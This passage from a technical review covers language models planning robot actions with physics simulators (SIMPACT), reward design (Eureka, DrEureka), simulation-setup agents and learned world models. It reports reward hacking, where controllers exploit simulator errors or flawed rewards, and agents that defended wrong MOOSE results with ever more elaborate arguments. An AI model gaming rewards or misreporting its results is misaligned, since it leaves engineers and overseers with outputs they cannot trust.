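The guessed shape has no real-world scale, so SIMPACT resizes it by the ratio of the measured object's diagonal to the guessed shape's diagonal. If a carton's measured diagonal is 0.3 m and its guessed shape's diagonal is 2 units, the scale factor is 0.15 metres per unit. A partly hidden object would probably come out too small, because the camera would measure only the visible part.

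### Ten plans and up to three revisions

Gemini next writes ten different plans. Each is a sequence of named actions with numbers, such as DESCEND by 0.15 m and then PUSH forward by 0.12 m. Some names are redundant, since MOVE could replace both LIFT and DESCEND, but Liu and colleagues kept them because Gemini planned better with them. In the bowl-stacking task, for example, it more reliably lowered the gripper before grasping the bowl and raised the gripper afterwards.

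The simulator runs all ten plans. For each one, Gemini receives images and the positions of the gripper and objects after every action. It then writes a new plan that can combine lessons from several failures. In one trial with the carton, some of the first plans pushed it too far or not far enough, and others toppled it. The revised plan pushed it the right distance and kept it upright.

SIMPACT simulates the revised plan, and Gemini judges whether it has reached the goal. If not, SIMPACT adds the attempt to the others in the prompt and Gemini tries again, up to three times in all. The arm then carries out the plan.

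The average times for the separate stages add up to 6.4 minutes. Gemini takes 3.7 minutes to write and revise plans, and the rollouts take 0.8 minutes.

### What the rollouts added

Liu and colleagues ran ten real trials of each task. They also tested three reduced versions of the system:

- without revision, Gemini picked the best of its ten plans after seeing the rollouts;
- without rollouts, it had to imagine the results;
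- with random proposals, a program drew 50 sets of gripper movements from a bell curve, and Gemini revised these after seeing the rollouts.

The table gives the successes in ten trials.

| Task | Full system | No revision | No rollouts | Random proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a carton without toppling it | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Stack one bowl in another | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lean a box upright against another | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
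| Arrange a rope in a U shape | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Squeeze Play-Doh into a square | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Push a bottle around an obstacle | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep coffee beans into a box | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean success rate | 71% | 46% | 14% | 4% |

The means in the last row are calculated from the paper's results for each task. The individual figures are imprecise, since eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. Each mean is based on 70 trials, so the large differences between the means are much more reliable.

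Showing Gemini the rollouts raised the mean from 14% to 46%, even when it could only choose among its original plans. Letting it revise the plans added about 25 points. The full system simulated at most three more plans than the version without revision, so extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain this second gain. Nearly all of the gain from revision came from the carton, the rope and the obstacle, where the first ten plans were often inadequate. Revision made no difference for the Play-Doh or the coffee beans.

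The last column shows that a simulator helps little without sensible plans to simulate. Removing either the rollouts or Gemini's proposals eliminated most of the success, so the simulator alone does not explain the 57-point difference between 14% and 71%.

These ablations are better evidence that simulation helps than the comparison with rival systems, which differ from SIMPACT in many ways besides the simulator. Even without rollouts, SIMPACT had a higher mean success rate than any of them. The vision-language-action model π0.5 failed every trial. VoxPoser and MOKA, which have a language model mark where the robot should move or make contact, succeeded in 0% to 20% of trials, depending on the task.

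CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with chains of five instructions, gives a more demanding comparison. SIMPACT completed an average of 2.78 instructions per chain. RoboFlamingo, an older system with robot training, completed 2.47, and the best trained system completed 4.53.

### More proposals, longer prompts

Doubling the number of initial plans from ten to twenty did not help consistently. Success rose from 80% to 90% with the carton, but it fell from 90% to 80% with the rope and from 60% to 20% with the bowls. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt made it harder for Gemini to reason, since each added rollout brings more images and positions. The carton task was less affected because its plans have fewer steps.

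The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If trying ten plans worked as well as trying twenty for the bowls, a gap of four successes in ten trials would occur by chance about one time in six. Liu and colleagues propose giving Gemini only the most informative rollouts, which would separate the benefit of trying more plans from the drawback of reading about them.

Three initial plans were too few, with 50% success for the carton and the bowls and 40% for the rope.

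### Why the other trials failed

The full system failed in 20 of its 70 trials. In half of these, Gemini did not find a workable plan even after its revisions. Leaning the box upright was the hardest task because only a narrow range of angles keeps it steady. With the rope, the initial plans were sometimes too similar for Gemini to learn much from them.

Perception and execution failures made up the other half. Perception failures came mostly from reconstructing a whole object from one view. In execution failures, the plan worked in simulation but not on the robot. For example, a bowl could flip over if it landed slightly off centre, and a squeeze could go wrong if the gripper was slightly out of line with the Play-Doh.

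A robot that watched the bowl while lowering it might correct such an error, but SIMPACT's robot executes its whole plan without looking again (open-loop control). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this lets small errors accumulate. They also built an optional replanning step, in which the system photographs the scene after a failure, updates the simulation and tries again, up to three times. Replanning rescued three of the six failed trials with the leaning box and both failed trials with the obstacle.

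These rescues do not show that the planner learned anything from the updated simulation. If each new attempt with the leaning box had the original 40% chance of success, three attempts would rescue about 78% of the failures without any learning. But the failed trials may have been harder than average, which would make the 50% rescue rate more impressive.

### How good a guess has to be

SIMPACT never measures friction or mass. Some tasks hardly depend on them, but pushing a carton does, as a short calculation shows. To slide a carton of mass m slowly along a table, the robot has to push with a force of μmg. If it pushes at height h, this force tends to tip the carton over its far bottom edge with a torque of μmgh. The carton's weight resists with a torque of mgw/2, where w is its depth in the direction of the push. The carton therefore slides without toppling as long as

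h < w/(2μ)

The mass cancels out, as it did for the sliding block. If a carton is 7 cm deep and the friction coefficient is 0.3, the robot can push it anywhere below 11.7 cm without tipping it. With a coefficient of 0.5, the robot has to push below 7 cm. A push at 5 cm works in both cases, so a rough estimate of the friction coefficient is good enough.

A very poor guess is not. Liu and colleagues varied the friction value and recorded how often the carton task succeeded:

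| Friction coefficient | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

With a friction coefficient of 0.01, the height limit for pushing the 7 cm carton would be 3.5 m, so the simulated carton never topples and the simulation can't show Gemini that a push is too high. With a coefficient of 10, the limit is 3.5 mm, and no practical push makes the carton slide. Gemini's guesses stayed between 0.3 and 0.5 in ten attempts, well inside the range that works, which removes much of the worry about guessed friction for this one task. Consistent guesses can still be wrong, though, and the friction of an unusually slippery table might fall outside Gemini's range.

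### Plans that work only in simulation

To measure the simulation-to-reality gap, Liu and colleagues compared simulated and real outcomes for 100 plans on five tasks. Half came from the full system and half were Gemini's first proposals, which they included to get more failures. The outcomes agreed in 89 cases. In the other 11, the plan worked in simulation but failed on the robot.

The 89% figure overstates how reliably success in simulation predicts success on the robot, because it includes poor plans that failed in both. On these five tasks, 35 of the full system's plans succeeded on the robot, and all of them must also have succeeded in simulation. Another 11 passed in simulation but failed on the robot, so about a quarter of the 46 simulated successes were false. That share would be somewhat lower if some of the unrevised proposals also worked.

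The false successes were most common with the Play-Doh (four of 20 plans) and the leaning box (three of 20). Liu and colleagues attribute this to both being sensitive to contact and material properties, and suggest using data from real interactions to correct the simulator.

Luo, Gao and Deng called robot control that relies only on a physics engine brittle. SIMPACT's results suggest that this view is too pessimistic for slow pushes and grasps, even with guessed parameters. They provide little evidence about fast movements such as throwing or catching, where a robot has less time to notice errors and no time to replan.

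Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VPTwin*, argue that planning entirely in simulation leads robots to accept plans that will fail. Their system simulates the same movements ten times, varying the friction, mass and starting positions. For the 7 cm carton, a guessed friction of 0.4 gives a limit of 8.75 cm, so a push at 8 cm passes. At 0.5 the same push topples the carton, and a simulation with that value would reveal the risk. DrEureka, which uses a language model to prepare robot training, also varies the physics this way.

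Xiao and colleagues feed all ten simulations to a video generator trained on real recordings, which predicts what the camera will see, rather than just counting how many simulations succeed. The robot acts only if a vision-language model approves both the predicted video and the simulation with the best-guess parameters. If no plan is approved after three revisions, the robot does nothing. The team compared this planner with SIMPACT in seven trials of grasping a cup and five of opening and closing a drawer, which are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

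### A model that only scores the outcomes

*Prompting with the Future* (Ning, Fang and Ma, 2025), which appeared six months before SIMPACT, gives the vision-language model a smaller role. GPT-4o divides a task into subgoals, chooses a camera view and picks the best simulated outcomes, but it never proposes a movement. Ning and colleagues reasoned that such models are good at judging pictures but poor at the fine detail of physical interaction.

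The movements come from the cross-entropy method, the same search that Zeng and colleagues used to fit physical parameters. For each step of the task, the method simulates 90 possible gripper movements per round, and GPT-4o picks the best from each group of results. After three rounds, the robot carries out the average of the final distribution. One step therefore requires 270 simulated movements, whereas SIMPACT simulates at most 13 complete plans for a whole task.

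The simulation is built from a handheld video of the workspace. The video shows objects from several sides, so less of each shape has to be inferred than with SIMPACT's single image. Reconstruction takes about 20 minutes, compared with two for SIMPACT.

The system was tested on eight tasks, with ten real-world trials of each. Its successes ranged from four out of ten for striking the lowest key of a xylophone to nine out of ten for putting a cucumber in a basket. It succeeded in 59% of trials overall, compared with 28% for VoxPoser, the best competing system. The tasks mostly depended on reaching the right place at the right angle, so they are a weaker test of motion prediction than pushing a carton without toppling it. For example, wiping up tea counted as a success if the sponge touched the spill.

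Ning and colleagues also removed parts of the system. With a fixed camera, the overall success rate fell to 20%, mainly because a view from above doesn't show whether the gripper is at the right height. Without the repeated rounds of search, it fell to 14%. They did not test GPT-4o without the simulator, so their ablations show how to present simulated outcomes to a model but not how much the simulation itself contributed.

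Liu and colleagues tried this approach on SIMPACT's tasks, and it failed every time. They explain that random movements are a reasonable starting point for picking things up and putting them down, but rarely come close to solving SIMPACT's tasks. Ning and colleagues' analysis partly supports this explanation, since their system most often failed because it didn't find a good movement within the allowed number of steps. But Liu and colleagues kept the original system's search settings, and other settings might have done better.

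The number of simulations matters, as it does in the comparison between LLMPhy and ordinary optimisers. A search can make up for poor starting points when the simulator is fast and the space of actions is small. This is much harder with a rope, because the robot must choose where to grip it and then a whole sequence of movements.

### Correcting the simulator from real evidence

SIMPACT's replanning step updates where the objects are, but not their friction or mass. If a wrong friction value caused a failure, the next simulation will contain the same mistake. Several systems from 2026 try to correct the simulation itself.

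*Agentic Real2Sim* (2026) rebuilds recorded episodes of real robots in MuJoCo. If the robot picked up a cup in the recording but the simulated gripper misses it, an agent tries small shifts of the cup and keeps a position in which the grasp works. The simulated grasp then matches the recording, but the new position may still be wrong, because the grasp may have failed for another reason, such as too little friction, that the shift compensates for.

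Estimating physical parameters such as mass requires different evidence, which the system by Qiu and colleagues takes from video. In *RigPI* (2026), a vision-language model makes an initial guess at the parameters and a differentiable simulator refines it. Both methods can still return a wrong mass, as happened with Cherian and colleagues' light box.

A robot can avoid this problem by choosing what to measure. *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (Adami, Zudaire and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to identify which parameters a requested simulation lacks and to assemble a sequence of movements that measure only those. A robot arm that can sense forces finds an object's mass and surface shape through contact, and the system derives values such as friction from these measurements.

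Changing how a language model uses a simulator can sometimes help more than improving the physics. *CoEnv* (2026) keeps the physical parameters at standard values for each kind of object, but has a coding agent write a complete program for up to three robot arms, run it in a digital twin of their workspace and debug it. The checks use the exact positions of objects in the simulator, so they depend less on a model's judgement of an image than SIMPACT's do.

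On five real tasks, this system succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a version in which GPT-5.6 Sol chose one action at a time. Both versions had the same simulator, so the difference must come from planning with whole programs. This probably helps because the agent can trace a failure late in the task to a decision near the start. Before the real arms move, another program calculates the space that each will pass through and rejects any overlap. No two arms collided in 100 real runs.

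Rehearsal adds less when the decisions are simple. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a robot moved blocks on a table using ready-made skills, and a vision-language model alone chose a correct plan in 93.3% of episodes. Checking its plans with a learned world model, trained on simulated copies of such scenes, raised this to 100%. The robot still completed only 83.3% of the tasks, mostly because the skills failed. Rehearsal can help SIMPACT's language model more because that model must also choose heights, angles and distances.

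Newer language models may also need rollouts less. Liu and colleagues ran their ablations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November 2026, language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every dedicated robot model. A newer model would therefore probably beat the 14% success rate measured without rollouts. Rollouts might still help a stronger model just as much, though, because it might also interpret them better.

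### A humanoid whose world is the simulator

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. No real robot carries out the actions afterwards. The simulator is the environment, as it is in PhysMent, and a model sees the result of an action only after taking it, so the models are not rehearsing their actions.

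The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, pouring water through a coffee filter and loading a dishwasher. Each model has five practice episodes per task, during which it can write notes and code. It keeps only those notes and code for ten scored episodes, which have different rooms, lighting and task details. Practice lets the model learn how the robot behaves, but the model can't try out a plan for a scored scene in advance.

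| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of the piano and abacus tasks, and of a task that involved fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor belt. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. Handling dishes and clothes was much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

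In these results, the best language models can control a complicated body in many situations, but this does not show how a physical G1 would perform. Simulators are least accurate for the kinds of contact involved in handling dishes and cloth, so some failures could come from the simulator as well as the model. Success also depends on the commands available. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot.

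Testing a model in a simulated body can also reveal problems that text tests miss. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday situations, both in text and with a simulated robot to control. In text, the models nearly always behaved safely. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home. A model controlling the robot has to recognise the knife through the camera, whereas in the text version the knife is already identified.

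## Simulator inputs written for robot training and engineering

In SIMPACT, the language model plans each movement of a slow robot arm. A robot that runs or juggles needs new motor commands many times a second, too often for a language model to write each one. Researchers instead train a small neural network, called a controller, by trial and error in simulation, and the language model writes the instructions for that training. Similarly, language models write the input files for engineers' calculations of heat or fluid flow.

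### Eureka and the reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a controller to collect as much reward as possible. A reward for success alone is usually too rare to learn from, so engineers add partial rewards, for example for moving closer to an object. In a survey cited by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, 92% of researchers and practitioners said that they design rewards by trial and error. Eureka gives this job to GPT-4:

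1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the code that defines the simulated robot's variables. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a controller with each function in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors.
3. A separate task score, which people have defined, measures how well each controller does the job.
4. The best reward function goes back into the prompt, with statistics on how each of its parts changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions.

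A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 training runs.

One of their examples concerns a simulated hand that must turn an object to a target position. As printed, GPT-4's first version adds the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earns more by keeping its fingers away. A later version replaces d with e^(−10d), which is worth 0.90 at 1 cm and 0.37 at 10 cm. The total becomes

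reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty

The new spin penalty is also flawed. It applies when the object turns faster than 0.5 radians per second, but it shrinks as the speed rises, from 0.61 at 0.6 radians per second to 0.007 at 1.5, so a controller could avoid it by spinning the object faster. Eureka keeps whichever function produces the best task score, so it can select a reward function that is based on faulty reasoning.

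Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on all nine simulated tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in another. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the best-known claim about Eureka, that its rewards beat the experts' on 83% of tasks, seems to count ties as wins. Eureka had the advantage of choosing among hundreds of candidates using the same task score used in the final evaluation, but the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards.

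The feedback helped. Removing the statistics on the parts of the reward lowered the average score on the nine tasks by 28.6%, and two rounds of 16 candidates worked better than one round of 32. But Eureka needs a person to supply the task score, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls Eureka's inability to define good performance a serious limitation.

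Eureka was also the first to train a simulated hand to spin a pen. GPT-4 had to identify which variables matter for this, such as the pen's orientation. The controller learned the finger movements through practice, so GPT-4 did not have to predict how the pen would move. The result is therefore much better evidence that GPT-4 can write rewards than that it can predict motion.

### Controllers that exploit the simulator

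When the same group ran a controller trained with plain Eureka on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, the robot's forward speed was 0.0 m/s. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, explain that a controller can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, which a real robot cannot always do.

Choosing the controller with the highest score makes this worse. Suppose 16 controllers would perform equally well on the real robot, but simulator errors shift their scores at random with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top score will be about 1.8 points too high, or about 2.4 points with 80 controllers. Training adds a much larger search, which can exploit errors in the simulated contact just as a planner exploits errors in a code world model.

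Even in a perfect simulator, a controller can score highly on a badly written reward without doing the task, as the spin penalty would allow. Researchers call this reward hacking.

DrEureka takes three precautions. It tells GPT-4 to include reward terms for safe and smooth movement, such as a penalty for high motor torque. It also uses domain randomisation, training the controller in many versions of the simulation with different friction, mass, gravity and other properties. This discourages tricks that work only at one exact friction value. Finally, it tests how much variation is reasonable by changing one property at a time and recording the values at which an already trained controller still succeeds. GPT-4 chooses which properties to vary and picks ranges within these limits. For example, it kept to the lower half of the range for restitution because the robot was not supposed to bounce.

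The table shows speeds on a real five-metre track. The target was 2 m/s.

| Reward | Randomised properties | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | None | 0.0 m/s |
| Human-designed | Human-designed ranges | 1.32 m/s |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 m/s |
| DrEureka | Full tested ranges | 1.43 m/s |
| DrEureka | Random choices within the tested ranges | 0.98 m/s |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choices, without the tested ranges | 0.09 m/s |
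| DrEureka | GPT-4's choices within the tested ranges | 1.66 m/s on average, 1.83 m/s at best |

The average of 1.66 m/s is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best version's speed, because Ma and colleagues identified that version by testing all 16 on the robot. Most of the improvement over plain Eureka came from the safer reward, which raised the speed to 1.21 m/s without any randomisation.

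The last rows also show that GPT-4 knew something useful about how friction or bounciness affects walking, because its choices within the tested ranges were much better than random ones. Without those ranges, 15 of the 16 controllers moved jerkily and dangerously, and many triggered the motors' safety cut-off. GPT-4 could reason about which properties mattered, but it needed simulation results to get the numbers right. Qiu and colleagues' systems had a similar weakness with step sizes.

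In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube. The best DrEureka controller turned it 9.4 radians, or about one and a half turns, compared with 3.2 radians for the human-designed controller. DrEureka's controllers averaged 4.7 radians but dropped the cube after about 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed controller held it for the full 20 seconds.

DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball. Isaac Gym could not accurately model the ball's soft, bouncy surface, but the robot stayed on a real ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, where a strap limited its movement. Randomisation can evidently make up for some missing physics, but too much of it harms performance. Very wide friction ranges made the walking robot push harder than necessary, which is probably why the full tested ranges worked less well than GPT-4's narrower ones.

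Eureka and DrEureka are now mostly of historical interest, and newer studies use Eureka as a baseline. *RDA* (2026) has GPT-5 examine the robot's behaviour visually, which should expose some reward hacking that Eureka's statistics would miss. *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier reward functions and compares its results with those of RF-Agent, which searches a tree of rewards. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra runs Eureka's procedure for comparison with a system that can revise more than the reward.

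The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes increasingly difficult training courses. The parkour skills learned on these courses worked on a real robot. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model rewrites the controller's code after each attempt, without any training. This needs far less computing, but according to the paper, large-scale training can reach a higher peak performance.

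### Runs that finish and results that are right

Engineers use finite element software to calculate how heat, stress or other quantities spread through an object, by dividing the object into small pieces and solving equations across them. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could operate one such program, COMSOL Multiphysics, on 15 problems with known answers. The best agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro. It wrote 20 first drafts per problem, then made 20 rounds of corrections using messages from COMSOL and comments from another language model.

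On average, COMSOL accepted 88% of the agent's lines of code. The agent produced a value of the right kind for only two of the 15 problems, and only one value was within 10% of the correct answer. That value was 20 °C, COMSOL's default temperature, and the correct answer was 18.3 °C. Mudur and colleagues treat the match as luck, so the agent did not convincingly solve any of the problems. The 10% limit is also a poor test for temperatures, since the same error is only 0.6% on the Kelvin scale.

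These models are old, but in fluid dynamics many simulations that run still give wrong results. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents that write input files for OpenFOAM, all using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It accepted a result only if the whole calculation ran, the solution was numerically sound, and the requested quantities, such as drag, met the task's criteria. The FoamBench benchmark consists mostly of variations on tutorials, while the paper's own ExtFoamBench has harder tasks, including pumps, shock waves and collapsing bubbles.

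| Agent | FoamBench: ran | FoamBench: accepted | ExtFoamBench: ran | ExtFoamBench: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 28.6% | 4.8% | 8% | 0% |
| Foam-Agent | 59.5% | 4.0% | 27% | 0% |
| ChatCFD | 34.9% | 16.7% | 13% | 0% |
| EasyFoam | 97.6% | 41.3% | 72% | 6% |

Foam-Agent completed far more FoamBench calculations than ChatCFD but had fewer acceptable results. Most of the failures do not seem to be near misses, because the three older agents still scored zero on ExtFoamBench when Yin and colleagues doubled the permitted errors. The reference answers come from other OpenFOAM runs, so an accepted result agrees with an expert's simulation but not necessarily with a real pump.

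The scores also depend on how success is defined. *CFDLLMBench* (2025), which introduced FoamBench, counts a case as a success if it runs and its solution is close enough to the reference. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports that the best published score by that measure on the 16 expert-written cases was 0.625 until an agent called FlamePilot beat it.

EasyFoam's advantage comes partly from expert-written instructions on how to build and check a case. On a subset of 63 tasks, the full system's acceptance rate was 55.6%. The rate fell to 49.2% without the ability to repair a case after running it, and to 36.5% without the expert instructions as well. Removing the instructions lowered the rate about twice as much as removing the repairs.

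A normal exit is weak evidence that a simulation ran as specified. In one task that required 500 iterations, the agent had copied a stopping rule from a tutorial, so the solver stopped after 145 without an error. The version of the system without repairs detected the conflict but did not change the file. The full system deleted the rule, reran the case and passed.

### A file that solves the wrong problem

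Wrong simulator settings don't always cause an obvious failure. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a simulation of moving atoms that should use time steps of 2 femtoseconds. Steps of 1 femtosecond give valid results but waste computing time, and steps of 10 crash the program. Steps of 3 corrupt the results without an error message.

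A wrong boundary condition can be just as hard to notice. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a substance diffusing through a plate with a hole in it. Nothing should pass through the wall of the hole, but one faulty input file makes the wall absorb the substance. The effect of the same mistake is easy to calculate for a thin strip of length 1.

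Let c(x) be the concentration at position x. Once the concentration has stopped changing, diffusion requires

d²c/dx² = 0

so c must be a straight line. Suppose that the left end is held at c = 1 and the right end is sealed. Nothing flows through a sealed end, so the slope there is zero and the answer is c = 1 everywhere. In MOOSE, the finite element software in this study, a sealed end is the default and needs no entry in the input file. Now suppose that the language model adds this one:

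```
[right_end]
  type = DirichletBC
  variable = c
  boundary = right
  value = 0
[]
```

The entry fixes the concentration at the right end at zero, so the substance flows steadily out of an end that should be sealed. The solution becomes c = 1 − x, which gives a concentration of 0.5 in the middle instead of 1. The root-mean-square error over the whole strip is 58%. The entry is valid, the solver converges without logging an error, and the graph is smooth, but an engineer could catch the mistake by checking the flow at the right end.

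Song and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are by giving language models 220 written requests. Among the files that ran, the share that contradicted an expert's version was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a slightly different test of newer models, the share was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The OpenAI models had reasoning turned off and every model had one attempt, so agents that reason and check their work may do better. Where the solutions could be compared, 56 of 63 faulty files gave results off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of 48 files that passed every check.

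The researchers found these faults with a program that reads the equations from the input file and compares them with the intended ones, without running the simulation. In a test on 1,313 deliberately altered files, it flagged 1,286 and accepted none. The researchers then gave the program's reports to the language models as feedback.

The reports helped more when the intended equations were accurate. When the models had to work out those equations from the request, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B wrote better files with the reports than with a simple instruction to check their own work, but GPT-5.4 and two other models wrote worse ones. GPT-5.4 often changed correct code to match its own misreading of the request. When an expert supplied the equations, all four models tested wrote better files with the reports than with self-checking.

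Asking the agent to explain itself may not help either. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defended wrong MOOSE results with sophisticated, consistent arguments and, when questioned further, only produced more elaborate defences. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) found that success on 14 OpenFOAM tasks depended on whether the agent stopped believing its set-up was correct when it saw an implausible value. The number of checks it ran was not decisive.

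That habit and choosing the right boundary condition both require some physical judgement, while getting a file to run mostly requires knowledge of the software. Acceptance rates are therefore better evidence of physical reasoning than whether a file runs, although the solver still does the calculation and expert instructions can supply some of the judgement.

### Training language models on simulated physics

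A simulator can also help to train the language model. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models on questions about random mechanical systems in MuJoCo, using no physics problems written by people. They then tested the models without a simulator, so any improvement was in what the models could do alone.

For each question, the language model writes several answers. An answer earns a reward if it is within 5% of MuJoCo's value, and nothing otherwise. The training algorithm then compares each reward R with the others for the same question:

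advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model can't learn from comparing them, so the algorithm draws another question. Most of the models trained on about 6,400 questions.

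All five models improved on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, by 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points. These gains are somewhat smaller than the 5 to 10 points stated in the paper's abstract. A gain of 5 points is only about four problems, but chance is an unlikely explanation because all five models improved. Qwen2.5-32B also rose from 34.4% to 52.3% on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian entrance exam.

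The gain from training depended heavily on the design of the questions. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 5.7% on the olympiad problems before training and 13.2% afterwards. It reached only 7.1% when the training included questions that a model could answer correctly while ignoring part of the system. Training on inverse questions, such as finding a block's mass from its speed, raised the score to only 5.8%, which is a little surprising because answering them requires the same equations.

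Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-weight model to imitate stronger models' solutions to 200,000 questions, but this worked worse than having it practice. Its olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%, although it did slightly better on simulated questions.

Some of the improvement may come from generally better calculation. The 32-billion-weight model also gained 4.4 points on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems with no simulated physics, and the researchers found fewer arithmetic errors in some of its solutions. To compare their simulated questions with existing training data, they trained the smallest model on ordinary mathematics problems alone. Its olympiad score rose to 10.0%, so more than half of the gain to 13.2% was possible without physics questions.

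## Comparisons with learned world models

Prabhudesai and colleagues' language models answered mechanics questions without running MuJoCo during the test. A language model that has learned enough physics might also predict the next state without a separate engine. Other researchers replace the engine with a network trained on images or video, which predicts what a camera would see. Both are learned world models, which learn to predict from data instead of using programmed equations.

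The main attraction of a learned world model is that it needs little initial information, such as a sentence or a photograph. A physics engine needs a shape, a position and a friction value for every object, and it has no laws that describe how a web page or a shop assistant behaves.

### Language models that predict the next state

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP, a planning method that uses the same language model as both agent and world model. Suppose the task is to rearrange coloured blocks, and an orange block is on a blue one. As the agent, the model proposes picking up the orange block. As the world model, it writes the next state, in which the hand holds the orange block and nothing is on the blue one. Monte Carlo tree search repeats this for many sequences of actions and returns most often to the promising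 ones. On a planning task, RAP with a 33-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 33% higher, in relative terms, than GPT-4 reasoning step by step.

Blocks are an easy case because a few sentences describe the whole state and nothing has to be measured. The search also let LLaMA evaluate many plans, while GPT-4 produced a single line of reasoning.

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues measured how accurately GPT-4 predicts the next state of a text game. They gave it the current state and an action, then compared its prediction with the game's actual next state. When the state changed, GPT-4 predicted the whole new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It had more trouble with changes that happen on their own, such as water warming on a lit stove, than with the direct results of an action.

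*Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model much newer than GPT-4, could simulate and solve Sokoban puzzles. In AlfWorld's household tasks, however, its prediction accuracy and success rate dropped sharply. Yu and colleagues therefore train agents to simulate more accurately. From each state, they try several sequences of actions in the real environment, and a language model condenses the results into one piece of reasoning. The agent learns to write such reasoning without trying the actions. Training still requires an environment that can be explored from any state, which a simulator provides.

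Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, improve a language model's predictions without retraining it, by adding a written theory to its prompt. They use a text game in which seeds need water, small herbivores need a grown plant and big herbivores need two. One copy of a small model, Phi-3-mini, predicts the next state. Another copy proposes theories about how things grow. Each theory H gets a score from the recorded transitions:

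score(H) = sum of log P(next state | state, action, H)

A theory with a higher score always replaces the current one. A theory whose score is lower by 1 replaces it with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%, which helps the search escape a mediocre theory.

When hard-coded agents collected the data, theories improved predictions for every type of transition. An agent that acted at random rarely made anything grow, and its data led to the worst predictions about growth. An agent that always chose the hardest transitions did not do well either, apparently because good theories need varied evidence.

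Levy and colleagues also trained agents to be curious. The simplest reward for curiosity is −log P, which pays 4.6 for a transition that the model considered 1% likely and 0.1 for one it considered 90% likely. However, a coin toss would pay 0.69 every time, although there is nothing more to learn from it. Another reward avoids this by measuring how much the newest theory has changed the prediction:

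|log P_old − log P_new|

For the coin toss, this falls to zero once the model predicts even odds. People can read the resulting theories, as they can read a code world model, but the language model still has to apply a theory at every step and may make mistakes.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains language models specifically to predict next states, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. The models predict what a computer would show after an agent's action in seven areas, including command lines, web pages and Android phones. Training begins with the recordings and related texts, continues with examples of reasoning about the next state, and ends with reinforcement learning that rewards accurate predictions.

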